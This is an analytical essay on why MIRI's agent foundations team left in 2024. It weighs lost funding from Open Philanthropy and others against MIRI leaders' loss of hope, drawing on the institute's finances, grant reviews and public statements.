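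Keeping the team from July 2024 to the end of 2025 would have cost roughly $0.8 million to $2.3 million. MIRI would then have finished 2025 with between $10.1 million and $11.6 million instead of $12.4 million. It would have been further below its reserve target but still far from insolvent.

The accounts rule out the simplest version of funder withdrawal, in which the money ran out and the jobs ended. Losing Open Philanthropy may still have mattered. With another $4.38 million a year, MIRI could have paid for theory, communications and governance together, and its leaders would not have had to choose between them so soon. They may have been forced to choose by the loss, and then chosen the programmes they believed in.

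An employee's description of MIRI's budgeting supports this. Duncan Sabien, replying to questions about *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* and speaking only for himself, wrote that MIRI tends to ask first whether a project is worth doing and then how to find the resources. He added that MIRI had a sense of which allies would fund specific projects if it fell short and made a compelling pitch. If this was also true in 2024, MIRI's leaders could have asked those allies for money before closing a team they wanted to keep. Sabien thought highly of agent foundations and called the team "a slam dunk at the time", but did not say whether anyone had asked the allies to fund it.

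### When MIRI asked the public for money

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had just made its first grant to MIRI, and MIRI's public fundraiser was going badly. With four days left, it had raised about $384,000, compared with $955,000 from the previous year's fundraisers and $597,000 from those of 2014. Soares said he would be concerned if donors now expected Open Philanthropy to meet MIRI's funding needs, or had read something MIRI did as a signal to scale back.

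A critic of MIRI offered another explanation, that donors might have believed the mixed review of MIRI's research that Open Philanthropy published along with the grant. After 2020, donors who had stepped aside because MIRI looked well funded might return once Open Philanthropy left, but donors persuaded by the criticism probably would not.

The year's totals suggest that the damage was limited. MIRI received $2.28 million in gifts and grants in 2016, including $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. Other donors gave the remaining $1.78 million, about 12 per cent more than the $1.58 million MIRI received in 2015. A few large gifts could have hidden a fall in giving among small donors.

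MIRI held a fundraiser in 2019 and then none for six years. MIRI says it did not need one because it had received so much in 2020 and 2021, and because it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. The second reason is direct evidence that researchers pulled back, since MIRI stopped making public appeals partly because it planned to do less research. It planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024 but cancelled it after finding that it had more than two years of reserves. It told readers that it did not urgently need money, but it still invited donations to find out whether people would support its new strategy.

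MIRI may have asked donors for money privately in years when it ran no public fundraiser. It attributed $134,589 of its spending to fundraising in 2022 and $158,442 in 2023, and most of the 2023 figure was staff salaries. MIRI was therefore paying someone to raise money, or at least to look after donors, in those years. The work may have included applying for funds on behalf of AI Impacts, preparing for a later appeal, or asking Open Philanthropy for another grant.

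MIRI asked the public for donations again in December 2025, with a target of $6 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing, and its middle estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million. It therefore needed another $6 million to have two years of spending in reserve (MIRI, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations.

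MIRI raised $1,802,437 from donors and secured the full match from SFF, for a total of $3,402,437, or 57 per cent of the target. It called this the strongest fundraising result in its history. More than two-thirds of the donors' money arrived on or after 25 December. Of about 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they provided 62 per cent of the donations. Many earlier supporters were evidently willing to pay for MIRI's new work, although the fundraiser's donations covered less than a quarter of its 2025 spending, not counting the match. The match is too large to fit within the 2025 gifts and grants in the first table, so MIRI presumably counted it in 2026.

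Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026. In January an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made to the institute. These gifts, the fundraiser's proceeds and the $10 million MIRI had expected to have left brought its reserves to about $26.3 million, enough to cover more than three years at the spending it projected for 2026.

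Moskovitz's gift shows that a major donor was willing to back MIRI after it turned to communications and policy. It also makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy's grants lapsed because Moskovitz permanently objected to supporting the institute. MIRI announced the gift as coming from Moskovitz and gave no reason for it, so it is not clear that Coefficient Giving's staff had any part in the decision.

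The gift is very weak evidence of Moskovitz's view of agent foundations. The team had left eighteen months earlier, and MIRI was asking for money to expand its communications and governance work. Moskovitz may have given because MIRI had stopped concentrating on theory, or he may have been willing to support MIRI all along. When MIRI's leaders let the team go in June 2024, they could not have known that $12.9 million would arrive within two years, but they still had about $17 million.

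## What funders said about why they gave, held back or left

Open Philanthropy put its doubts about agent foundations in writing in 2016, when it made its first grant to MIRI, and then increased the annual amount each time it renewed the grant. Its staff explained the early grants at length and the later ones in a few sentences. They do not appear to have explained publicly why the grants stopped.

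### The 2016 review

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation behind the first grant. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge because MIRI worked outside universities on problems that few other people studied. Beckstead's team decided to have specialists assess individual papers, and MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth concerned a computer system that reasons reliably about computations like its own.

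Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each written result. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews. No outsider reviewed logical induction, the newest result, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

| Result | Who reviewed it | Verdict |
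|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection (Fallenstein and Kumar) | Two advisers and an outside academic | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors (Kosoy) | Two advisers and outside academics | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | Two advisers and outside academics | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Online learning with unbounded delays | Two advisers and outside academics | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
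| Logical induction | Christiano and Daniel Dewey, after a presentation | None published separately |

Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research they might support. They were less sure about the potential than the progress, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be valuable if pursued effectively. The advisers compared the total amount of work they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought such a student would be substantially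 more productive with supervision.

That comparison made an institute that had spent $1.65 million in 2015 look bad, but it covered only the five results. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on.

The advisers agreed strongly on one further point, that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Their low opinion was therefore partly a forecast about AI. If p is the probability of that early arrival, the value of the research is

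p × (value if AI arrives that way) + (1 − p) × (value otherwise).

If the research is worth 1 unit when AI arrives early through deep learning and 10 units otherwise, its expected value is 7.3 units when the probability of early arrival through deep learning is 30 per cent, but only 2.8 when it is 80 per cent. A funder who saw deep learning succeed could therefore lose most of its interest in agent foundations without changing its view of the theorems. This gives the common-cause explanation a plausible mechanism on the donors' side. However, nobody at Open Philanthropy seems to have said that they reasoned this way about MIRI after 2020.

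Beckstead and his colleagues thought they could defend any grant between nothing and $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000, about what they expected to give a strong academic group, as the amount that would best signal their attitude. Several of their reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values in depth as early as 2001, when very few people paid attention to it. MIRI was also unlikely to attract money from ordinary research funders. Its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it owed them something for that. The reviewers might also be wrong, since Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

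The staff also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and that MIRI's researchers had too little experience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy said there was "a strong chance" it would renew MIRI's grant the following year, but warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable. Its follow-up plans also allowed for renewal if MIRI produced impressive results from the machine-learning agenda it had just started, or had some other kind of positive impact. So from the beginning, MIRI could keep its largest donor without convincing it that agent foundations research was valuable.

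### Whether the review could have recognised progress

MIRI had predicted the result, telling Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

Soares later said he had told Beckstead there was an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would judge the online-learning paper "good" on its own, and a 20 per cent chance for the paper on inductive coherence. MIRI valued the two papers because their approaches had turned out to be incompatible, which a reader could not see from either one alone. Soares meant that the papers carried little evidence about MIRI's output. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he meant that the outside reviews carried little evidence, and they then put significant weight on what their own advisers thought of the same papers. Soares called this an honest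 miscommunication and said he should have taken more care to be clear.

The force of MIRI's prediction is easier to see with numbers. Soares believed that MIRI had made progress, so his 8 per cent is roughly the chance of a good review given real progress, which leaves a 92 per cent chance of a poor one. Suppose a poor review had a 97 per cent chance if MIRI had made no progress. Someone who began undecided and then read a poor review should put the probability of progress at

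0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.97) ≈ 49 per cent,

which is almost where they started. If reviewers would instead have recognised real progress half the time, the same poor review should bring the probability down to

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.97) ≈ 34 per cent.

The value of the review depends on whether Soares was right about the reviewers. There is some evidence that he underrated them. They were not uniformly dismissive, and they singled out the Fallenstein and Kumar paper as work that relatively few computer scientists could have done. But reviewers can recognise difficult mathematics without being able to tell whether it brings anyone closer to a theory of trustworthy agents. Dewey and Christiano's views count for more than the academics' reports on that question, because they engaged with the research for longer.

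A critic of MIRI pressed this point against Soares. Both men had worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda. If MIRI could not convince someone like Dewey, the critic argued, a lack of merit was a better explanation than a lack of understanding. The critic was also surprised that MIRI had submitted papers of modest technical quality to a review that would plainly test it. Soares answered that MIRI had put out only ten papers on its technical agendas in the relevant period, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to review one of the papers he thought would have made a better impression.

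Soares also blamed himself for how the conversations with Dewey went. He had tried to say which specific failure of an AI system each line of theory would prevent, although MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through the conversations, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, and Soares found many misunderstandings in the write-up.

The review was weak evidence about MIRI's progress. It gave the least scrutiny to the result MIRI thought most impressive, and the most to papers MIRI had never expected to hold up on their own. The finding of low relevance is harder to dismiss, because doubts about how anyone would apply a theory of ideal reasoning to a working AI system don't depend on how impressive any one paper is.

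### Dewey's argument

Dewey published a fuller account of his own views in 2017, some months before the next grant. He wrote about what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations concerned with giving a complete and principled description of how an agent should reason and decide. It included logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust between agents.

After staff spent more than 100 hours on detailed versions of MIRI's case, Dewey fell back on a simple one. In that version, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene after some point. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how the system should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they should first understand what they are building.

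Soares thought this was a decent summary but corrected the part about small mistakes. He worried about early choices that look minor but prove hard to undo. His example was the early 1970s decision about how the C programming language would mark the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He did not think advanced AI had to be free of bugs, and he expected most seriously flawed designs either not to work or to go wrong in ways their makers would notice.

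Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he doubted that better ones would apply to the systems people were going to build. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent that no computer could run in full. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. Engineers would have to approximate any such theory to use it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

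He was also struck by how few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, and he took seriously the possibility that they neglected it for social reasons. He believed this had happened in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, where he thought MIRI had made a significant advance that most professional philosophers had failed to take up. But a few philosophers who had studied that work closely thought well of it. He had no comparable endorsement of the work on agent design, and the advisers he trusted most were unconvinced.

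Dewey's other objection was that it looked more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to consult people in unfamiliar situations. He drew on Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a vague grasp of human wishes to see that it should ask its users what to do and not manipulate them. If such training worked, agent foundations would have little to add. Dewey admitted that this argument was loose, and that learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to make safe in a system far more capable than any human. MIRI had argued in its 2016 fundraising appeal that aligning AI could be many times harder than building it, and anyone who believed that would have less faith in Dewey's alternative.

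Dewey estimated that the theory had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping to align early advanced AI if researchers brought it to maturity and did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other alignment work.

Despite the 10 per cent figure, Dewey was "excited to support at least some" of the research. Few other funders would support it, so a donor's money would make a real difference if the work turned out to matter, and MIRI could use new money at once. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether it had been underrated, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. If Open Philanthropy had followed his argument, it would have kept its grant roughly level until that question was settled. Instead it more than doubled its yearly support within months and ended it a few years later.

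### Logical induction and the 2017 increase

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improving those probabilities over time. It treats each probability as a price in a betting market. The prices are good enough when no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

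Open Philanthropy had no outside opinion of this result when it decided on the 2016 grant. By October 2017 it had a very favourable review from an unnamed machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy renewed its support earlier than planned, at $1.25 million a year, and called the review a significant reason.

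One enthusiastic reader is limited evidence, particularly when a funder has been looking for some time and the reader already cares about AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff seem to have understood this. They wrote that their advisers' opinions, on balance, still left them sceptical, and that they would not usually give any group so much because of one review. They had come to accept a more modest claim, that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

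A MIRI result had impressed an eminent outsider, so outsiders could evidently recognise good work of this kind at least sometimes. That makes the lukewarm reviews of the earlier papers somewhat more informative than Soares had suggested when he defended MIRI the year before. The outsider's reaction also suggests that the 2016 review undervalued MIRI by not having an outsider read its best result.

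The critic who argued with Soares had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable. The critic later conceded the bet.

Open Philanthropy gave another reason for the increase, unrelated to MIRI's research. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, and it feared a large one would look like a strong endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several more, so a large grant to MIRI would stand out less. Part of the increase therefore reflects the growth of Open Philanthropy's programme.

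### How a committee set the last two grants

A committee, rather than a single programme officer, recommended the 2019 and 2020 grants. This was an experiment by Open Philanthropy for some of its largest grantees in effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material the organisations submitted and met to discuss each organisation. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and the average of the votes determined the grants.

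Averaging lets one enthusiast raise a grant without persuading anyone else. Suppose four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give $6 million. The average is $2 million. If the fifth member goes up to $11 million, the average rises to $3 million, although the other four haven't changed their minds. Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority or consensus decisions partly to leave room for individual judgement. An organisation's grant also grows when the total budget grows and its share stays the same.

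The two grant pages give almost no other reasons. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and in 2020 it repeated this almost word for word. In its 2016 review, it had promised a deeper reassessment after two years. If the staff carried one out, they don't seem to have published it, and the committee's page includes a warning that donors sometimes overestimate the depth of Open Philanthropy's investigations.

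The order of events does not fit a simple loss of confidence. Open Philanthropy stated its doubts about agent foundations most explicitly in 2016, when it gave least, and its yearly support kept rising while it said its view of the pros and cons had barely changed. Since it funded the institute generously despite its low opinion of the theory, that opinion alone can't explain why the funding ended.

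MIRI's turn to the 2017 programme may explain part of the rise, since a donor unconvinced by theory could hope that the new work would do better. When the programme failed, the donor would have lost much of its reason for giving so much. On this reading, the donor lost confidence in the new programme rather than in agent foundations, which it already doubted. The grant pages neither confirm this nor rule it out.

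### The missing explanation

No known public statement from Open Philanthropy, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explains why the support of 2020 and 2021 did not continue. SFF may have no collective reason to report, because its assessors change from round to round. When a commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why it would not sponsor such research, MIRI (2024) cited its leaders' lack of hope in agent foundations. The reply was about what MIRI was willing to pay for and did not address its donors' views.

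Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022, within weeks of the end of the period covered by its last grant to MIRI. It gave the committee's work to two teams, one that built up the pool of people working on global catastrophic risks and one that supported effective altruism in global health. Neither team was an obvious fit for a mathematical research institute, so MIRI may have lost the only people at Open Philanthropy who were used to funding it.

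However, a renewal on Open Philanthropy's usual schedule would have come in 2021, when the committee still existed. Open Philanthropy also does not link the committee's end to any grantee.

The committee's members worked from material that each organisation submitted, so a renewal in 2021 would probably have required MIRI to describe its plans. Those plans were still unsettled, so MIRI may also have had nothing it wanted to submit. If so, this would count as researchers retreating, but from fundraising in general, and it would not be evidence of what MIRI thought of its theorists.

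### Good Ventures' exits in 2024

The clearest public case of withdrawn Open Philanthropy funding came in 2024, the year the agent foundations team left MIRI. Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and would not expand into new ones for the time being. The exits made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It had already told the grantees immediately affected. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Good Ventures explained that its leaders had spread their attention over too many causes.

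It did not list the sub-causes. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, named research on whether digital minds could matter morally as an area Good Ventures would not enter. People close to the affected groups added wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and gene editing. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a contributor said that Good Ventures had supported much of the research organisation Rethink Priorities' work on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months, and that another donor, the Navigation Fund, had committed to sustaining only the insect part.

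Dustin Moskovitz defended the decision in a long exchange on a public forum. He wrote that every cause he funded took his attention and energy as well as his money, because people held him responsible for whatever his money made possible. He thought the term "PR risk" was too narrow for this. He did not want to keep funding things he would not defend, and he hoped other donors would take them up. He also wanted to give more of his attention to AI safety, which would have favoured agent foundations if he counted it as technical alignment research.

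Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, made much broader claims in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said the change came between mid-2023 and early 2024, when in his view Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided.

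Habryka's written comments from 2024 were more relevant to agent foundations. He wrote that MIRI could not get Open Philanthropy's money and that, as far as he could tell, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski could not get it for the work they thought most important. He also claimed that Open Philanthropy would never state its conditions openly, but would give grantees less and less until they understood or lost everything. He said several of its staff had confirmed to him that an organisation could lose funding for all its work because some of it fell in an excluded area.

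Habryka knew the funders well, but Lightcone had lost funding from Open Philanthropy, and he described some of what he wrote as speculation. His examples of organisations that lost funding this way were Lightcone and several education and community programmes. None was an agent foundations group, and he did not report that Open Philanthropy had refused any application from Garrabrant or Demski.

Another commenter's explanation was a shortage of staff. Open Philanthropy's website listed only two people making grants for technical AI safety, and their grants went mostly to a few organisations and scattered academics. A team that small would pass over much research even without a policy against it. Habryka replied that the technical grants still came to about $50 million a year. At that scale, a funder could have dropped agent foundations entirely without exceeding the limits Good Ventures gave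 for its exits. Ten per cent of the technical grants alone would be $5 million, several times what MIRI's theory team probably cost.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, responded to such claims in late 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He confirmed one restriction, that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said his team could still refer those projects to other donors. He disputed that Good Ventures supplied 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and said staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough. The discussion did not cover agent foundations.

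The closest anyone came was in the exchange with Moskovitz, where Habryka named decision theory and MIRI among the things whose loss would drive away thoughtful people. He said in the same comment that he did not know the full list of exits.

Even if agent foundations was on that list, the exits came too late to be the reason MIRI lost its general support. Habryka dates the change to mid-2023 at the earliest, at least 18 months after the last instalment of the 2020 grant was due. The exits could only have affected theorists who looked for new funding afterwards. Berger warned at the time that Open Philanthropy would set a higher standard for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention, and an unfamiliar theorist without an employer could well have failed to meet it.

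Good Ventures relaxed some of the restrictions in October 2025. Berger wrote that it was now open to work on digital minds, more right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future. He did not mention agent foundations, either as a past exclusion or as an area it would now consider.

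## What MIRI's leaders said about why they turned away

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have explained publicly why its grants to MIRI stopped, but MIRI's leaders published their reasons each time they changed direction. They gave up different things at different times, and they kept funding agent foundations for more than three years after their first and best-known admission of failure.

### Two programmes side by side

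When Soares publicly described the 2017 programme in November 2018, he wrote that the problems of agent foundations were still "a major focus" at MIRI. He thought both programmes had the same purpose, which he called deconfusion, meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, until later mathematicians worked out the concepts needed to understand it. He warned that anyone who was not excited by MIRI's theoretical results probably would not like the new work either. While concentrating on the new work, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem.

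Soares had practical reasons for adding a second programme. The only way MIRI knew to speed up agent foundations was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. MIRI had also raised enough money to try new directions without dropping agent foundations, and the speed of recent progress in machine learning had alarmed many of its staff.

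He also thought that researchers probably had to clear up some confusions before they could start on others. If so, extra people and money can speed up the work only so far, and a theory that needs many steps may not be ready when powerful AI arrives. In 2018, Soares instead concluded from this that trying to influence the wider field was not the best use of MIRI's efforts.

Soares acknowledged that money affected MIRI's plans that year. MIRI had decided to keep most new results private, and he expected this to make fundraising harder because donors would see less of what they were paying for. He wrote that such drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it now seemed workable partly because funding was less of a bottleneck.

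### What failed in 2020

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 programme but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's 2020 update, Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep their main efforts on it. He did not know whether the staff had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the work was slow, and he argued that people working to a deadline should abandon a slow project for one that might finish in time.

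That was a judgment of the 2017 programme. In the same update, MIRI praised two pieces of theoretical work, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, and explained that researchers often get stuck because they are using the wrong concepts for a problem. Demski contributed a list of his work from the year, including an argument he considered a fairly large result in decision theory. Among other options, MIRI was considering becoming a home for a wider range of research approaches, which might have suited the theorists.

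Still, the reasoning about deadlines also counted against agent foundations. MIRI had started the 2017 programme partly because hiring engineers could speed it up. If even that programme was too slow, the older theoretical one, which depended on a few rare mathematicians, was probably too slow as well. Soares did not draw this conclusion in the 2020 update.

### Worth funding, but not worth expanding

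For 2021 and 2022, the leaders chose what MIRI later called "smaller-scale support" for agent foundations and the rest of the 2017 programme. The theory team stayed the same size, and nobody tried to enlarge it.

A MIRI employee explained the thinking on a public forum in 2022. If an idea had "a tiny scrap of hope" and lacked money, MIRI wanted someone to fund it, whether the work happened at MIRI or elsewhere. MIRI would commit all its resources only to an idea with a significant amount of hope. Several lines of research were promising enough to fund, but none justified that full commitment. As the employee understood them, Soares and Yudkowsky thought MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly to affect whether humanity survived. The employee added that neither man had reviewed this account.

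By 2022, MIRI's leaders had already stopped trying to expand the team and were not spending their own time on its research, but they still paid its salaries.

Yudkowsky was also publicly pessimistic during this period. In September 2021 he answered questions from a group of invited and mostly anonymous people. When one of them asked how he would reassign the field's researchers, he first said he didn't know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and dismissed most alignment research as fake, pointless or predictable. He also doubted that more money would help, because he thought it would mostly pay for more low-quality work. His short list of exceptions included people who had worked for MIRI and had come up with useful ideas "here and there".

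The following year MIRI (2022) announced *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He also explained why he thought the research community, including MIRI, was failing to prevent such a catastrophe.

Soares's and Yudkowsky's later statements point mainly to how much time they thought was left as the reason they stopped supporting theoretical work. Pessimism alone does not explain the change. In 2014, according to a press report that a MIRI employee later quoted, Soares put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at only 5 per cent, yet he helped write the agent foundations agenda that same year. He evidently thought a problem with poor odds could still be worth working on.

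### The strategy update of January 2024

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications now came ahead of research. MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time unless governments slowed AI development, and less pessimistic about governments doing so. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of.

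The new hope in governments reversed the leaders' earlier views. When somebody in the 2021 conversation asked Yudkowsky about creating public fear of AI research, he asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve. He thought that even with any plausible amount of coordination, the problem was still technical. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI's strength was research, not outreach. By 2024 the leaders had lost hope in their research and found another use for their attention and money, and either change would have weakened the case for keeping a theory team.

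MIRI had polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023 on when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52. A simple model shows how much such a forecast matters to slow research. Suppose a theory needs another 20 years of work, and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it has not arrived already. If there is an even chance of AGI within 30 years, the chance that the theory is finished first is

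(½)^(20/30) ≈ 63 per cent.

With an even chance within nine years, it is

(½)^(20/9) ≈ 21 per cent.

The research loses two-thirds of its chance of mattering, much as Open Philanthropy's advisers had feared in 2016.

In a footnote, Bourgon gave a further objection from Soares and Yudkowsky. They believed that humans at their current level of intelligence should not be trying to align AI, and that humanity should first make people smarter, for example by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people. If they are right, extra time would do little to save a programme that relies on today's mathematicians. Bourgon noted that people at MIRI had different levels of hope about alignment research.

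Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, published her disagreement in the same update. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought research was its greater strength in the longer term. She did not expect much regulatory success in the next one to three years, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks. She also wanted MIRI to hire more experimental researchers.

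Thiergart's dissent supports research in general more clearly than it supports agent foundations. She wanted to draw on the theorists' experience to produce frameworks regulators could use, for instance to set safety standards. A researcher trying to prove tiling theorems would have had to change direction under her plan too.

Bourgon also wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. In April, Harlan Stewart, who had just joined the communications staff, told newsletter readers that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes. The growth he described was in communications and in a new group studying the technical side of AI regulation. The group was Thiergart and one colleague, who hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year.

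Stewart gave no hint that the theorists might leave. But Demski recalled in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process, and later the search for grants and jobs, took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. The leaders were therefore probably discussing the team's future while MIRI was still saying publicly that its research programmes would continue, and they likely changed their minds before the announcement.

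### The parting of June 2024

MIRI announced the decision in its newsletter of 14 June 2024. The agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue its work as independent researchers. As AI advanced, the team's sponsors, Soares and Yudkowsky, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time, and they had turned to other priorities. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, as well as the fiscal sponsorship described earlier, but decided that parting ways "made the most sense".

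MIRI praised the researchers for "stellar work" and said they had made a real attempt at one of the most important problems facing humanity. It did not mention a shortage of money.

One reader found the decision hard to reconcile with MIRI's new campaign to halt the development of advanced AI. The reader argued that the point of a halt is to use the extra time, so if MIRI thought these problems needed solving eventually, it should have wanted to sponsor the people working on them. Even if MIRI planned to wait for smarter humans, the reader added, those humans would benefit from earlier research.

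Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more in future. He said the leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the research existed. He also said MIRI remained open to alignment projects, including those that would be useful only if a halt occurred.

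Bensinger's answer suggests that lack of time was not the leaders' only objection. A successful halt would have removed that objection, so MIRI could have kept the team to prepare for one. The leaders might have thought a halt too unlikely to plan around, or trusted smarter people to start the work again. But Bensinger was also saying that they rated agent foundations below other alignment research they were still willing to support. No leader seems to have published a technical criticism of the team's recent results to justify that ranking, so outsiders don't know the reasons for it.

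### Why the leaders' refusal to act as sponsor matters

Under a fiscal sponsorship, outside donors would have paid for the team, removing almost as much of its cost from MIRI's budget as its departure did. MIRI's staff already did the administration for AI Impacts, and fiscal sponsors commonly charge a fee to cover such work. If MIRI's leaders had believed in the team's work but been unable to afford it, they would have had strong reason to accept this arrangement.

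MIRI's leaders stopped paying for agent foundations and also chose not to host the work with other people's money. That second decision is the strongest evidence in any of their statements that researchers pulled back.

The refusal doesn't show that donors were ready to pay, however. MIRI's leaders may have asked a few donors and heard little enthusiasm, or expected the group to run short of money within months. They would then have had to either cover the salaries or close the group a second time. In that case, both their own loss of hope and their low expectations of donors would have contributed to the decision.

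A more generous reading is that the team was better off on its own. An adviser who was helping the researchers look for a new organisation at first thought the split was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it, but changed their mind after talking with the team. An organisation devoted to agent foundations could raise money, choose its agenda and control its budget, and the researchers would no longer depend on people who had lost hope in their work. Another commenter thought that separation would free MIRI to take political risks. The theorists might also find it easier to raise money from donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

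The second point is somewhat persuasive. MIRI was now campaigning for a worldwide halt to frontier AI research, and a donor who opposed that might be happy to fund mathematics but not want to give money to MIRI.

But these arguments better explain why the team might stop being MIRI employees than why MIRI would refuse to be its fiscal sponsor. A sponsored group would have had its own budget and, presumably, its own agenda, so only the association with MIRI's politics would have remained. The adviser was still arranging another sponsor in the weeks around the announcement, and MIRI could have held the money until one was ready.

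We don't know what the researchers themselves wanted, and this matters because if the team preferred to separate completely, we can infer much less about the leaders from the refusal. Demski took part in the decision process, but he did not write which outcome he had argued for. MIRI also did not rule out such arrangements permanently, since at the end of 2025 it was holding restricted money for the Eisenstat Research Program.

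### Whether a research judgement hid a funding problem

If MIRI was short of money, it had a reason to hide the shortage. Stewart wrote in April 2024 that MIRI planned to raise funds that year, and new donors might take the loss of old ones as a warning. A change of strategy would make the organisation look in control.

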